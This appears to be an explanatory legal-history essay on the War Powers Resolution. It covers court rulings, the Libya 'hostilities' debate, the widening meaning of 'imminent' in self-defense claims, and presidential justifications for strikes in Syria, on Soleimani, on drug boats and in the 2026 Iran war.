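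When 111 members of Congress sued over the tanker war, a seemingly clearer case, another judge found a political question and observed that their dispute was "primarily with fellow legislators". In 1990, Judge Harold Greene declined to stop the first President Bush from attacking Iraq, ruling that the suit was not ripe because a majority of Congress had not yet taken a position.

*Campbell v. Clinton* challenged the Kosovo bombing campaign, which had continued past sixty days without explicit authorization from Congress. The trial judge in 1999 and the appeals court in 2000 ruled that the members of Congress who sued lacked standing because they could have tried to stop the war by legislation. The appeals judges disagreed about whether anyone else could have brought the case. Laurence Silberman thought the word "hostilities" was too imprecise for a court to apply, while David Tatel thought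 judges could apply it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. When Representative Dennis Kucinich sued over Libya in 2011, a federal judge again dismissed the case for lack of standing, as Marquette Law School's faculty blog reported.

All of these rulings assume that Congress can protect itself. That assumption was more reasonable when Green ruled, eight months before *INS v. Chadha*. Since *Chadha*, judges have told members of Congress to use a legislative remedy that the president can veto. The executive branch's letters and opinions became almost the only precedents on what "hostilities" means.

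### Libya and the national-interest test

In February 2011 Muammar Qadhafi's forces began attacking protesters and rebels in Libya, and by mid-March they were preparing to retake Benghazi. On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. Obama met with congressional leaders the next day, ordered strikes on March 19, and reported to Congress on March 21. By the end of the month he had handed the lead to NATO.

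The legal basis for starting the operation is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), which records advice that the office gave before the first strikes. It has two parts:

1. The operation must serve a sufficiently important national interest. The office found two, which were stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the Security Council.
2. The operation must not amount to a "war" in the constitutional sense. That depends on its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration". Generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" qualify, and these typically expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

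The office had used the second part to conclude that neither sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 nor sending about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995 was a war. But it called deploying ground troops in Bosnia "more problematic" than air or naval operations, because the troops would be harder to withdraw and more likely to die.

The grounds for using force without Congress's approval had become much broader than those in section 2(c) of the Resolution, which recognizes only one emergency, an attack on the United States or its forces. The office acknowledged that Libya involved no immediate need for self-defense, and treated section 2(c) as a statement of policy that did not limit the president. It also argued that the 60-day limit supported the president's position, because a law that makes him stop after sixty days "makes sense only if" he may start without permission. But the deadline makes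 equal sense as a safeguard against a president who had no right to start.

The office relied heavily on past practice, citing Panama, Somalia, Bosnia, Haiti and Yugoslavia among others. Presidents have acted alone for two centuries, and Congress has mostly tolerated it. That history is evidence of how the Constitution works, but practice from the years when Congress had no easy way to object and the courts would not hear challenges is weaker evidence.

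The first part of the test would probably forbid few interventions, if any. Most wars threaten the stability of some region. The Security Council's credibility is at stake whenever it authorizes force, and it cannot authorize force if the United States vetoes the resolution. The office also left the judgment to the president, asking only whether he could "reasonably determine" that the interest was important. The second part does set a limit, but it applies to the operation the president expects to fight, and the actual operation may last longer. NATO's campaign in Libya lasted until the end of October.

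### How Obama chose between his lawyers

The April 1 opinion covered the start of the war but not the May 20 deadline. According to Goldsmith's *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering* (2018), White House counsel Robert Bauer told Obama around May 10 that he had a "looming" legal problem.

Obama's lawyers disagreed about whether American operations in Libya were still hostilities. *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate* (Savage, 2011), in the *New York Times*, reported that Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought they were. In their view, Obama had to end the operations or scale them back. Bauer and Koh thought the operations fell short of hostilities, and Obama agreed with them. Another press account, quoted in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel...* (Morrison, 2011), adds that Attorney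 General Eric Holder backed Krass and that her office considered the drone strikes hostilities too.

Normally the Office of Legal Counsel collects the views of other departments and then gives an opinion. The attorney general or the president can overrule it but almost never does. This time, the White House asked Krass informally for her office's views, along with those of the other lawyers, and Obama chose among them. Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, argued that a president who decides a legal question himself will be strongly inclined to uphold his own policy. Goldsmith, who had run the office under George W. Bush, thought Krass and Johnson had clearly read the law correctly. Koh's position surprised him because Koh had spent 25 years as the leading academic critic of presidents who went to war on their own authority.

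Trevor Morrison, a law professor at Columbia, was more cautious about the press accounts, which presumably came from officials with their own agendas. If they were accurate, he thought, the damage would outlast the Libya conflict. The office is supposed to give its best view of the law, while a department's lawyers may look for the best defensible argument for what their department wants. If a president gives both equal weight, he can usually find lawyers who will approve his plans, and the office will learn to approve them too. Bauer (2018) later questioned this ideal, arguing that lawyers in a national security crisis do not work by a "best view" standard and that the standard restricts a president's legal options too much.

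Obama wanted to continue the operation, and he also decided whether the rule applied to it. Nobody disputes that he had the power to overrule his lawyers. He gave Congress his legal explanation on June 15, nearly four weeks after the deadline, and Koh defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. The committee had also invited the lawyers who lost the argument, but they declined to come, according to emptywheel's blog post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar's-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*.

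### Koh's four limits

Koh told the senators that four limits, taken together, kept Libya outside the 60-day rule:

- The mission was limited. American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a UN resolution written for that purpose.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. None had died, and none were in active exchanges of fire.
- The risk of escalation was limited, because there were no ground troops and little chance of a wider war with heavy casualties.
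- The military means were limited. The United States mostly supplied refueling and intelligence, and its own strikes were aimed at air defenses or, when Predator drones carried them out, at particular targets.

By late June, according to newspaper figures that Morrison quotes, American warplanes had struck Libyan air defenses about 60 times since the handover to NATO, and drones had fired missiles at Libyan forces about 30 times. Koh argued that this was a tiny fraction of what the United States had dropped on Yugoslavia. He also stressed that his claim was narrow, and that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four limits had been missing.

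For precedent he cited Lebanon, Grenada, the Persian Gulf and Somalia, where earlier administrations had not applied the deadline despite worse fighting. These examples are awkward for his argument, because Congress had declared by law that the deadline applied in Lebanon, with Reagan's signature, and both houses had voted for the same finding on Grenada. The four cases are alike mainly in that a president declined to admit that hostilities existed, and by 2011 those refusals were being used as evidence of what the word meant.

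Koh's historical argument is stronger. He said that the Congress of 1973 was "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces" and with the danger that a president would trap them in a war they could not easily leave. Vietnam had begun with small commitments that grew until Congress was practically powerless to end them, and an air campaign with no troops on the ground is much easier to stop. He found some support in the text, where the deadline follows the "introduction" of American forces "into hostilities", which suggests concern for the people being sent. Section 5(c), which *Chadha* made useless, speaks instead of forces "engaged in hostilities", wording that would better fit a one-sided bombing campaign.

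Other evidence points the opposite way. The House committee preferred a broad word, and Section 2(a) states the law's purpose as ensuring the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president, which concerns who decides on a war and not only who gets hurt in it. Koh himself listed secret bombing campaigns among the 1973 Congress's recent experiences. The Friends Committee on National Legislation argues that the Constitution's framers left presidents a limited power of defense, not a power to wage any war that seems safe for American troops.

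Congress did little to settle the matter. Many members were angry, as the Daily Herald reported, but until mid-June the leaders of both parties mostly agreed with Obama. The Republican speaker, John Boehner, said on June 1 that the administration had met the law's requirements, and criticized it only later. John Kerry, the Democrat who chaired the committee, reasoned much as Koh did, saying, "No American is being shot at." On June 24 the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, and then 238 to 180 against restricting money for it. The Senate never voted on the authorization Koh had asked for.

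### Force without soldiers

A drone's crew can work thousands of miles from the target. If hostilities are defined by danger to American forces, a drone strike hardly counts. It meets Koh's second limit however many people it kills, and it mostly meets his third, since he measured escalation largely by ground troops and American casualties. It also hardly counts as "war" under the constitutional test, which depends on the exposure of American personnel too. The same is true under the 1975 definition of hostilities, because there is no exchange of fire when only one side can reach the other.

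In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* (2014), Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, made this case in detail and extended it to cyber operations, robots and autonomous weapons. He expected these weapons to put more distance, in both time and space, between the harm and the person who ordered it. He also saw a problem with the Resolution's condition that "United States Armed Forces are introduced" into hostilities or foreign territory, because its drafters had people in mind. If a machine on its own is not "armed forces", a president could conclude that sending one across a border requires no report, let alone a withdrawal. That would go well beyond Libya, where Obama reported within 48 hours and his lawyers argued only about the withdrawal deadline.

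Koh's first and fourth limits still apply when a president fights with machines, and a drone campaign on the scale of Kosovo would fail at least the fourth. The reported view of Krass's office also shows that government lawyers could consider unmanned strikes hostilities. But Koh's reading restrains a president only if later lawyers keep all four limits. The Trump administration cited the lack of risk to American forces when it defended its strikes on alleged drug boats.

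Jensen notes that some ethicists worry war will become too easy an option when the attacker risks so little. A possible reply, based on Koh's historical argument, is that Congress can most safely leave low-risk force to the president, because no army is stranded abroad if the policy fails. This is partly right, but the country under attack may retaliate against Americans elsewhere, and the president is the one who estimates that risk. American casualties have also been one of the few things that reliably got Congress to act. In both Lebanon and Somalia, it set a deadline only after Americans had died. A campaign without American casualties removes that pressure, which makes an automatic deadline more useful.

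Jensen proposed amending the Resolution to cover the armed forces' "supplies or capabilities" as well as their personnel, and violations of another country's sovereignty as well as hostilities. The Resolution would then apply to drones and autonomous weapons whether or not the other side could return fire. It might also apply to a single surveillance flight or a minor computer intrusion, and presidents who were reluctant to report a war would probably find reasons not to report those either.

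## 2001 to 2020: how "imminent" widened and reasons came after the strike

The 60-day limit applies to American forces in combat only if the fighting counts as "hostilities". Their authority to strike first depends on the meaning of "imminent", which the executive branch loosened three times between 2002 and 2016. Some recent bills on autonomous weapons make an exception for an "imminent threat", and that exception would cover whatever the phrase now means.

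### The *Caroline*

In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, a British force crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to the rebels. John Forsyth, the American secretary of state, demanded an explanation for the "outrage". The colony's lieutenant-governor called the attack a necessary measure of self-defense, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. In 1841 Daniel Webster, by then secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

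Under Webster's test, an attack must be close in time, and the defender must be nearly certain it is coming. The defender also needs evidence of a particular attack, because nobody can show that force is the only way to stop an attack they cannot describe.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 may be stricter still. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", which, read literally, requires a state to wait for the attack. Oona Hathaway (2023), in *How the Erosion of U.S. War Powers Constraints Has Undermined International Law*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the older right to act just before an attack survived the Charter. If it did, the *Caroline* standard sets its limit.

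Suppose a militant group bombed an American consulate three months ago. Intelligence agencies believe its commander is planning another attack, but do not know where or when. The local government cannot arrest him. On Tuesday night he will sleep in an isolated farmhouse that a drone can reach, and after that he will probably disappear for months. Under Webster's standard the president may not kill him, because nothing shows that an attack is close and officials have until Tuesday to deliberate. The president could order a strike if the group's truck bomb were already on the road to an embassy and only a missile could stop it.

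### 2002: uncertain time and place

In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the September 2002 National Security Strategy, George W. Bush's administration argued that this standard suited an older kind of enemy. Lawyers had traditionally looked for a "visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces". Terrorists and hostile governments with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would give no such warning. The United States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", and might act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

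This loosened the requirement that an attack be certain. It also loosened the requirement that the attack be near, because officials who do not know when an attack will come cannot show that it will come soon. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), writing for the Brookings Institution, objected that the administration was stretching preemption, which stops an attack that is about to happen, to cover preventive war, which stops a danger from growing.

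Under the administration's reasoning that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", the president could now strike the farmhouse if the commander is trying to buy nerve gas. The argument for a strike is much weaker if the commander has only car bombs, although the strategy set no minimum size for the threat.

### 2011: no specific plot

Barack Obama's administration went further on evidence. In September 2011, an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and reputed al-Qaeda leader. The Justice Department's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), an unsigned white paper, sets out three conditions under which such a killing would be legal: capture is infeasible, the operation follows the laws of war, and an informed, high-level official has decided that the person poses an imminent threat.

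The department then explained that an imminent threat does not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" will take place "in the immediate future". It said officials should also consider their own "window of opportunity", the risk to civilians, and the chance of preventing later attacks. An al-Qaeda leader's recent involvement in activities that posed an imminent threat would support a finding that he still posed one, if there was "no evidence suggesting that he has renounced or abandoned such activities".

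If the commander in the farmhouse is a senior al-Qaeda leader, the president may now kill him even if the commander has only car bombs. The president would probably still be allowed to kill him if the intelligence about a new attack turned out to be worthless, because the commander bombed a consulate three months ago and there is no report that he has given up such attacks.

The definition served a narrower purpose here than in 2002. Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and the department relied on that law as well as on self-defense. Its lawyers added imminence as an extra condition because the target was a citizen with a right to due process. Loosening that condition weakened a safeguard within a war that Congress had approved, which is less serious than using a loose definition to start a new war.

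### 2016: a list of factors

By the end of Obama's presidency, a similar definition of "imminent" applied to the first use of force against another country or on its territory. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) listed the factors the administration weighed: the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, its likely scale, whether it belonged to a continuing pattern, and whether it could be stopped later with less incidental harm. Immediacy had become one factor among several, and a strong case on the others could outweigh it. Officials did not need to know where the attack would happen or what form it would take if they had a "reasonable and objective basis" for thinking it imminent.

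The list came from a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Hathaway notes Bethlehem's acknowledgment that his principles did "not reflect a settled view of any state". By 2016 the United States had adopted this part of them. Yet Opinio Juris' *The President's Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) found little or no new legal ground in the White House's account, which suggests that the position had changed well before the administration set it out in one place.

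The White House added that once a country has lawfully used force against a group, it need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities have not ended. The country must still respect other countries' sovereignty and use no more force than necessary.

The administration would now probably consider the farmhouse strike lawful even if the commander had no connection to al-Qaeda. He belongs to a continuing campaign, Tuesday may be the last chance to strike him, and no civilians are nearby. If a drone finds his deputy the following month, nobody has to consider imminence.

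### Is the wider test still a test?

Supporters of the wider test make a serious argument that waiting can be too dangerous when attackers plan in secret. The September 11 hijackers bought tickets and boarded as ordinary passengers, so a government that had to wait until their preparations were complete would have had no time to act. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, told Parliament in 2004 that states must be able to defend themselves against further imminent terrorist attacks even without specific evidence of where an attack would occur. The U.S. Justice Department quoted him with approval.

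The best chance to stop an attack may also come long before it begins. A commander who can be located now may be untraceable on the day his bombers set out. Even if he is found that day, he may be in a crowded city, where a missile would also kill bystanders. If a government waits, innocent people in both countries could die.

The argument for acting early against weapons of mass destruction is mainly arithmetic. A one percent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certain attack that would kill 1,000. If the certain attack justifies acting early, it is hard to see why the one percent chance never could. But the calculation also has to include the harm done by acting on a mistaken estimate. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of suspected weapons, and searchers found no stockpiles. Congress had authorized that invasion,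 so it isn't an example of a president acting alone, but it does show how wrong intelligence about a hidden threat can be.

The main objection to the 2011 definition is that it may always be satisfied. The Justice Department told decision-makers to assume that certain al-Qaeda members were "continually plotting", that the government might not know of every plot, and that it therefore could not be confident "that none is about to occur". These assumptions hold on any day, and they hold better when the government knows less. The blogger Marcy Wheeler concluded in emptywheel's *Im-mi-nent* that the department had defined imminence "so as to have no meaning". The ACLU, the American civil liberties organization, added that the department took for granted that the target is a senior al-Qaeda leader. It compared this to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be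 useful.

The window of opportunity also measures a different period from the one Webster asked about. It is the time left before the defender can no longer strike the target, rather than the time left before the enemy attacks. That time is limited for anyone who moves around, including people who will never attack.

A trigger that every leader of a group satisfies every day is a categorical exemption for that group, and the real decision becomes whether someone belongs to it. Defenders can reply that membership is a meaningful limit, and that soldiers in an ordinary war may attack sleeping enemy soldiers. That reply works for al-Qaeda, because Congress had approved that war, but not where imminence is the only justification for starting to fight. The department also maintained that no court was an appropriate forum for reviewing such killings, so officials of the branch that wanted to strike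 would apply the test unchecked.

A government could accept part of the case for widening "imminent" without accepting all of it. It could reasonably call an attack imminent without knowing which building terrorists intend to bomb, and still refuse to count a lack of information as evidence that an attack is coming.

### Hathaway on the spread of self-defense claims

Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, studied how international law changed as presidents made broader claims of self-defense. She compared the text and drafting history of Article 51 with the letters that governments must send to the Security Council when they invoke it, and with American speeches, legal opinions and press releases. Before 2001, relatively few states had sent letters citing only a threat from a non-state group. By the end of that year, Canada, France, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Poland had joined the United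 States and Britain in invoking self-defense against the group behind the September 11 attacks. Such letters have since become common.

The United States also argued that it could attack a group inside a country whose government was "unwilling or unable" to stop the group, and used this argument in 2014 to justify strikes on the Islamic State in Syria. Hathaway cites a count in which thirteen states have endorsed the doctrine, six have objected and ten have been ambiguous. Most states have taken no position, and the United States appears to treat their silence as consent.

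The United States next extended its self-defense claims to cover armed groups as well as states. In June 2017 an American fighter shot down a Syrian government jet that had bombed a US-allied militia. The Pentagon called this "collective self-defense", though apparently no Americans were in danger. In Somalia, commanders used the same idea to justify supporting local partners with strikes that policy would otherwise have restricted. An American official told the International Crisis Group that "collective self-defense is really close air support without authorization".

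Other governments used these arguments. Turkey invoked Article 51 in 2019 to attack some of the same Kurdish forces that the United States had claimed a right to defend. Vladimir Putin cited the same article when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, claiming to answer a request for help from two separatist regions. Hathaway concludes that weakening Congress's control over war has also weakened the international prohibition on force, because other states can reuse each new American claim.

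Hathaway's evidence that governments reuse American arguments is good, particularly for the claims against non-state groups. The link back to Congress is harder to establish. Presidents facing al-Qaeda might have made the same claims under a stronger War Powers Resolution, and British lawyers, who work under a different constitution, helped develop the wider standard. Hathaway also says that other states have stretched Article 51. Putin seems likely to have invaded Ukraine even without a precedent, and his legal argument met widespread skepticism. The more modest finding is still important for anyone drafting an exception, because it suggests that a government that widens one for its own use has little control over who uses it next.

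### Reasons that arrive late

Hathaway also complains that the public could follow these changes only through speeches, press releases and occasional statements, because the government had released no formal legal opinions on them. When a reason becomes public only after a strike, officials may have worked it out beforehand and kept it private, which prevents outsiders from objecting in time. Or they may have settled on it afterward, in which case nobody applied it when the president was deciding.

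Government lawyers made the legal argument for killing al-Awlaki, whatever its merits, before the strike. The Office of Legal Counsel dated its opinion July 16, 2010, fourteen months before the drone fired. The public first saw a version of the reasoning in February 2013, when NBC News obtained a Justice Department white paper (Crook, 2013, *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*).

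### Syria, April 2018

On April 7, 2018, the Syrian government used chemical weapons in Duma, a suburb of Damascus, and killed dozens of people. Six days later the United States, Britain and France attacked three chemical-weapons sites. The Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) gives the legal justification for the strikes and is dated May 31, nearly seven weeks after them.

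The office said it had given the same advice before the strikes, and WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says* reported that the advice was oral, so the only evidence of what the lawyers said in April is the office's own account. That account is believable because the argument was not new. The lawyers relied on the national-interest test from Libya and did not claim that Syria was about to attack Americans. The interests they named were regional stability, the humanitarian catastrophe, and deterring the use of chemical weapons. The legal blog Take Care published an unofficial text, apparently about an earlier American strike on Syria in April 2017, that lists the same three interests. Goldsmith (2018), in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria Brings Obama Legal Rationales*, also found that the opinion followed straightforwardly from Obama-era opinions, including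 one previously unknown outside the government.

So the office probably had its reasons before the Syria strikes and only published them late. But writing them down afterwards gave it an advantage, since it could describe the operation that had taken place. Lawyers who advise before a strike have to consider that missiles may miss or that Russian troops may die. By May 31 the office knew that the missiles had all hit their targets within minutes of each other.

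As evidence that Congress accepts unilateral force, the office also counted "more than eighty reports of hostilities" that presidents had submitted since 1973 without relying on a statute. That description is awkward for presidents who had avoided reporting hostilities. Only one president had ever cited the subsection that would have started the 60-day clock.

### Soleimani, January 2020

On January 2, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. He commanded the Qods Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with militias abroad. The strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, who led the Iraqi militia Kata'ib Hizballah. On December 27, 2019, the militia had attacked an Iraqi base and killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia in response, and the militia's supporters then damaged the American embassy in Baghdad.

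The administration defended the killing at first by saying that it had stopped an imminent attack:

- On January 3, Donald Trump said that Soleimani had been planning "imminent and sinister attacks", as KHOU reported.
- On January 9, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that intelligence agencies did not know "precisely when" or "precisely where" the attacks would have come. The next day he said that there had been "specific information on an imminent threat", including to embassies, and that the two statements were consistent, according to PolitiFact.
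- On January 10, Trump said he believed that the targets would have been four embassies.
- On January 12, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that he "didn't see" specific evidence about four embassies but had expected attacks on embassies. Crisis Group also quotes him as saying that an attack had been due "within a matter of days".

Pompeo was right that his two statements could both be true, because under the 2016 factors a threat can be imminent even when nobody knows the date or the place. But most people probably understand "imminent" in a sense closer to Webster's, and Esper's "matter of days" encouraged them to.

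Congress had meanwhile received a formal, classified notification on January 4. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the classification "highly unusual", The Washington Times (2020) reported. A separate law gives the president 30 days to explain changes in the legal framework for using force. The White House met that deadline with its *Notice on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, dated January 31, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on February 14.

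In the notice, the administration described the strike as a response to "an escalating series of attacks" by Iran and its allied militias, meant to protect Americans, deter Iran and weaken the Qods Force. It mentioned the president's power to act against a "threat of imminent attack", but did not say that Soleimani had posed one. It went further on international law, arguing that although "the threat of further attack existed", the earlier attacks had "justified sufficiently" the use of self-defense. Representative Eliot Engel, the committee's chairman, said in a statement reproduced in the United States Institute of Peace's *White House Justification for Soleimani Strike* that the notice proved Trump's public explanation false. Lawfare concluded more narrowly that the administration had abandoned its claim of an imminent attack.

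Engel's conclusion is too strong, because the notice had a classified annex and a government can drop an argument because it no longer needs it. The change still matters, since the new argument justifies a different kind of force. Without an imminent threat, the strike has to count as a response to an ongoing campaign, or it begins to look like the retaliation the Senate committee wanted to exclude in 1973.

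The Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020) is dated March 10, after the strike, but the office said it had advised beforehand that the president could rely on his constitutional authority and on the 2002 law authorizing force against Iraq. According to the memo, senior officials had concluded at the time that Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for further attacks on Americans. Such plans would easily meet the 2011 definition of an imminent threat, though not Webster's. The Justice Department released the memo, heavily redacted, only in July 2021, after the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued, according to Anderson's *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike* (2021).

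The legal basis was probably not an afterthought. The Congressional Research Service (2020) recorded that the national security adviser had publicly cited both the Constitution and the Iraq law by January 8. But the factual reason changed, from an attack that was about to happen to attacks that had already happened. Democracy Now! relayed an NBC report that Trump had authorized the killing seven months earlier. That fits a long-considered response to Iran better than the sudden discovery of a plot, but it does not disprove a new threat in January, because presidents approve plans they may never use.

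The memo also shows why it is valuable to write the legal justification before a strike. On January 7 Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq, injuring Americans but killing none. In March the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that later events "appear to have confirmed" the assessment that the strike would not provoke a major escalation. Lawyers writing on January 1 could not have used that evidence and would have had to explain why the risk was acceptable.

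The Senate passed a resolution against further hostilities with Iran on February 13, the day before the committee released the notice. The House agreed in March, and Trump vetoed the resolution in May. The reporting law that Congress had enacted in late 2017 had a clearer effect because it led to a written explanation that anyone could compare with the television interviews. After the April 2017 strike on Syria, before that law existed, the administration had published no legal rationale.

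## 2024 to 2026: boat strikes, Venezuela and the Iran war

Before 2024, presidents avoided the 60-day limit mostly by arguing that an operation was too intermittent or too safe to count as hostilities. In 2026 Donald Trump argued that a ceasefire had ended hostilities in the Iran war, which had killed thousands of people. When he resumed the bombing, he claimed a new 60-day period. He continued even though Congress ordered him to stop through a procedure it had created in 1973 and never before completed.

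### The Houthis, the drug boats and Maduro

In January 2024 Joe Biden began about a year of strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. According to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, a summary of a May 2026 discussion for congressional staff, his administration relied on a suggestion in the Office of Legal Counsel's 1980 opinion that strictly defensive action might not be an "introduction" of forces into hostilities. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who spoke at the discussion, thought this argument fitted neither the law nor the facts. The argument is easier to accept for a destroyer shooting down a missile than for a year of air raids. Trump's own campaign against the Houthis in 2025 ended after 52 days, before the resolution's 60-day deadline.

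On September 2, 2025, American forces began destroying boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. Trump reported the first strike to Congress. The War Powers Resolution required a report by September 4, so its sixty-day limit on hostilities without congressional authorization ended on November 3. That month an unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", and that these strikes did not do so. Drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

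Koh had needed four limits together to keep Libya outside the rule. The official's argument rests almost entirely on one of them, the low risk to American forces, and would let a president kill any number of people who cannot shoot back. Bridgeman and Finucane identify another problem in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*. The boats were in international waters, so Trump had no reason to report the September strike as a deployment to foreign territory. He could only have been reporting hostilities, yet by November the administration no longer counted the same kind of strike in the same waters as hostilities. The administration might answer that it had reported as a courtesy, since presidents have left unclear since the 1970s whether they report out of obligation.

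On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, who was under indictment in New York. Officials described the raid as law enforcement with military support. Congress had not authorized it, and it ended too quickly for the deadline to matter. Senators then tried to pass a war powers resolution on Venezuela, but Vice President JD Vance cast the tie-breaking vote that defeated it (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*).

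### Iran: the first sixty days

Trump had already bombed Iran once, in June 2025. He wrote to congressional leaders on June 23. Four days later the Senate voted 53 to 47 against taking up a resolution by Senator Tim Kaine to bar further attacks, according to Wolfensberger, a columnist for *The Hill*. In the House, the Republican Thomas Massie held back a similar measure while the ceasefire between Iran and Israel lasted.

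The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, was much larger. American and Israeli strikes that day killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. By early May, 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran had died. Just Security called it the most significant American military action without congressional authorization since the Korean War.

Trump reported the war to Congress on March 2, which made May 1 the sixtieth day. On April 7 he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. Meanwhile, the Navy blockaded Iranian ports. On April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, as the administration understood the law, "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire".

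On May 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Hostilities Against Iran Over, Warns of More Threats* (2026), the White House could either tell Congress that it needed the extra thirty days or declare the war over. Trump declared it over, writing to the leaders of both houses that there had been "no exchange of fire" between American forces and Iran since April 7, and that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated". He also warned that Iran remained a significant threat. He did not say that he was withdrawing forces from the region, and the blockade continued, as the news outlet NOTUS reported.

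Trump told reporters that day that he did not think the Resolution's demand for congressional approval was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, although in the letter he promised to keep Congress informed "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". At an event in Florida he said, "We're in a war." Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said the administration was complying with only some parts of the law, to stay on good terms with Congress, according to Truthout, a left-wing news site.

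### Did the ceasefire end the hostilities?

The core of the administration's argument is sound. The Resolution requires a president to end his use of the armed forces within sixty days, and a president who actually ends it on day 36 has complied. If Iran attacked an American ship five years later, hardly anyone would say that the count should resume at day 37. A ceasefire that holds also ends hostilities under the executive branch's 1975 definition, which requires exchanges of fire. And Trump admitted in writing that hostilities had begun on February 28, which most presidents have avoided doing.

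The United States, however, kept using force. On April 19 a Navy destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian vessel, the *Toushka*, and Marines came down from helicopters to seize it. One could perhaps defend the May 1 letter by saying that the Iranian crew did not shoot back, so there was no "exchange". That defense no longer held on May 4, when American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles aimed at ships in the Strait of Hormuz and destroyed six Iranian military speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

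The blockade raises a separate problem because it counts as force even when nobody fires. In the *Prize Cases*, over Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports in the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that proclaiming a blockade is conclusive evidence of a state of war. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Office of Legal Counsel called a blockade "a belligerent act", and the Kennedy administration called its own a "quarantine". By May 8, the military was enforcing the blockade of Iran with more than 200 aircraft and 20 warships.

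Those deployment figures come from a June 7 letter in which 38 Democratic senators asked Trump to publish the legal opinion behind his claim (Sen. Kelly's office, 2026). The senators also quoted the State Department's legal adviser, who had written in April that deciding whether a conflict is over "must be fact-based" and must consider the parties' intentions as well as their actions. By the senators' account, he thought a ceasefire or peace talks did not end hostilities if the parties were still planning or threatening to fight. Hegseth had been saying that American forces were "locked and loaded", and the commander of American forces in the region testified on May 14 that an armed conflict with Iran still existed because of the blockade.

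The State Department was writing about international law, under which an armed conflict could in principle continue after hostilities had ended under the Resolution. But the House committee in 1973 wanted "hostilities" to be broader than "armed conflict", so it is hard to see how an armed conflict could be under way without hostilities. Bridgeman and Hathaway accused the administration of "trying to have it both ways", because the administration also argued that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979.

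Finucane noted in late May that the administration had not published its exact interpretation. He guessed that it might exclude operations that rely mainly on the threat of force, or that respond to someone else's fire. Either exclusion would help explain how the administration treated the May 7 US airstrikes on the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that the government did not regard the strikes as restarting the war or breaking the ceasefire (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026), so the administration apparently considered them compatible with having terminated hostilities against Iran.

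### Congress orders a withdrawal

Opponents of the war tried joint resolutions, which Trump could veto, and concurrent resolutions under section 5(c), which he could not veto but could probably ignore after *Chadha*. In March, only 47 senators voted to end the war, but on May 19 the Senate voted to bring a joint resolution out of committee. A concurrent resolution failed in the House on a tie and then passed on June 3 by 215 to 208, as Lawfare reported.

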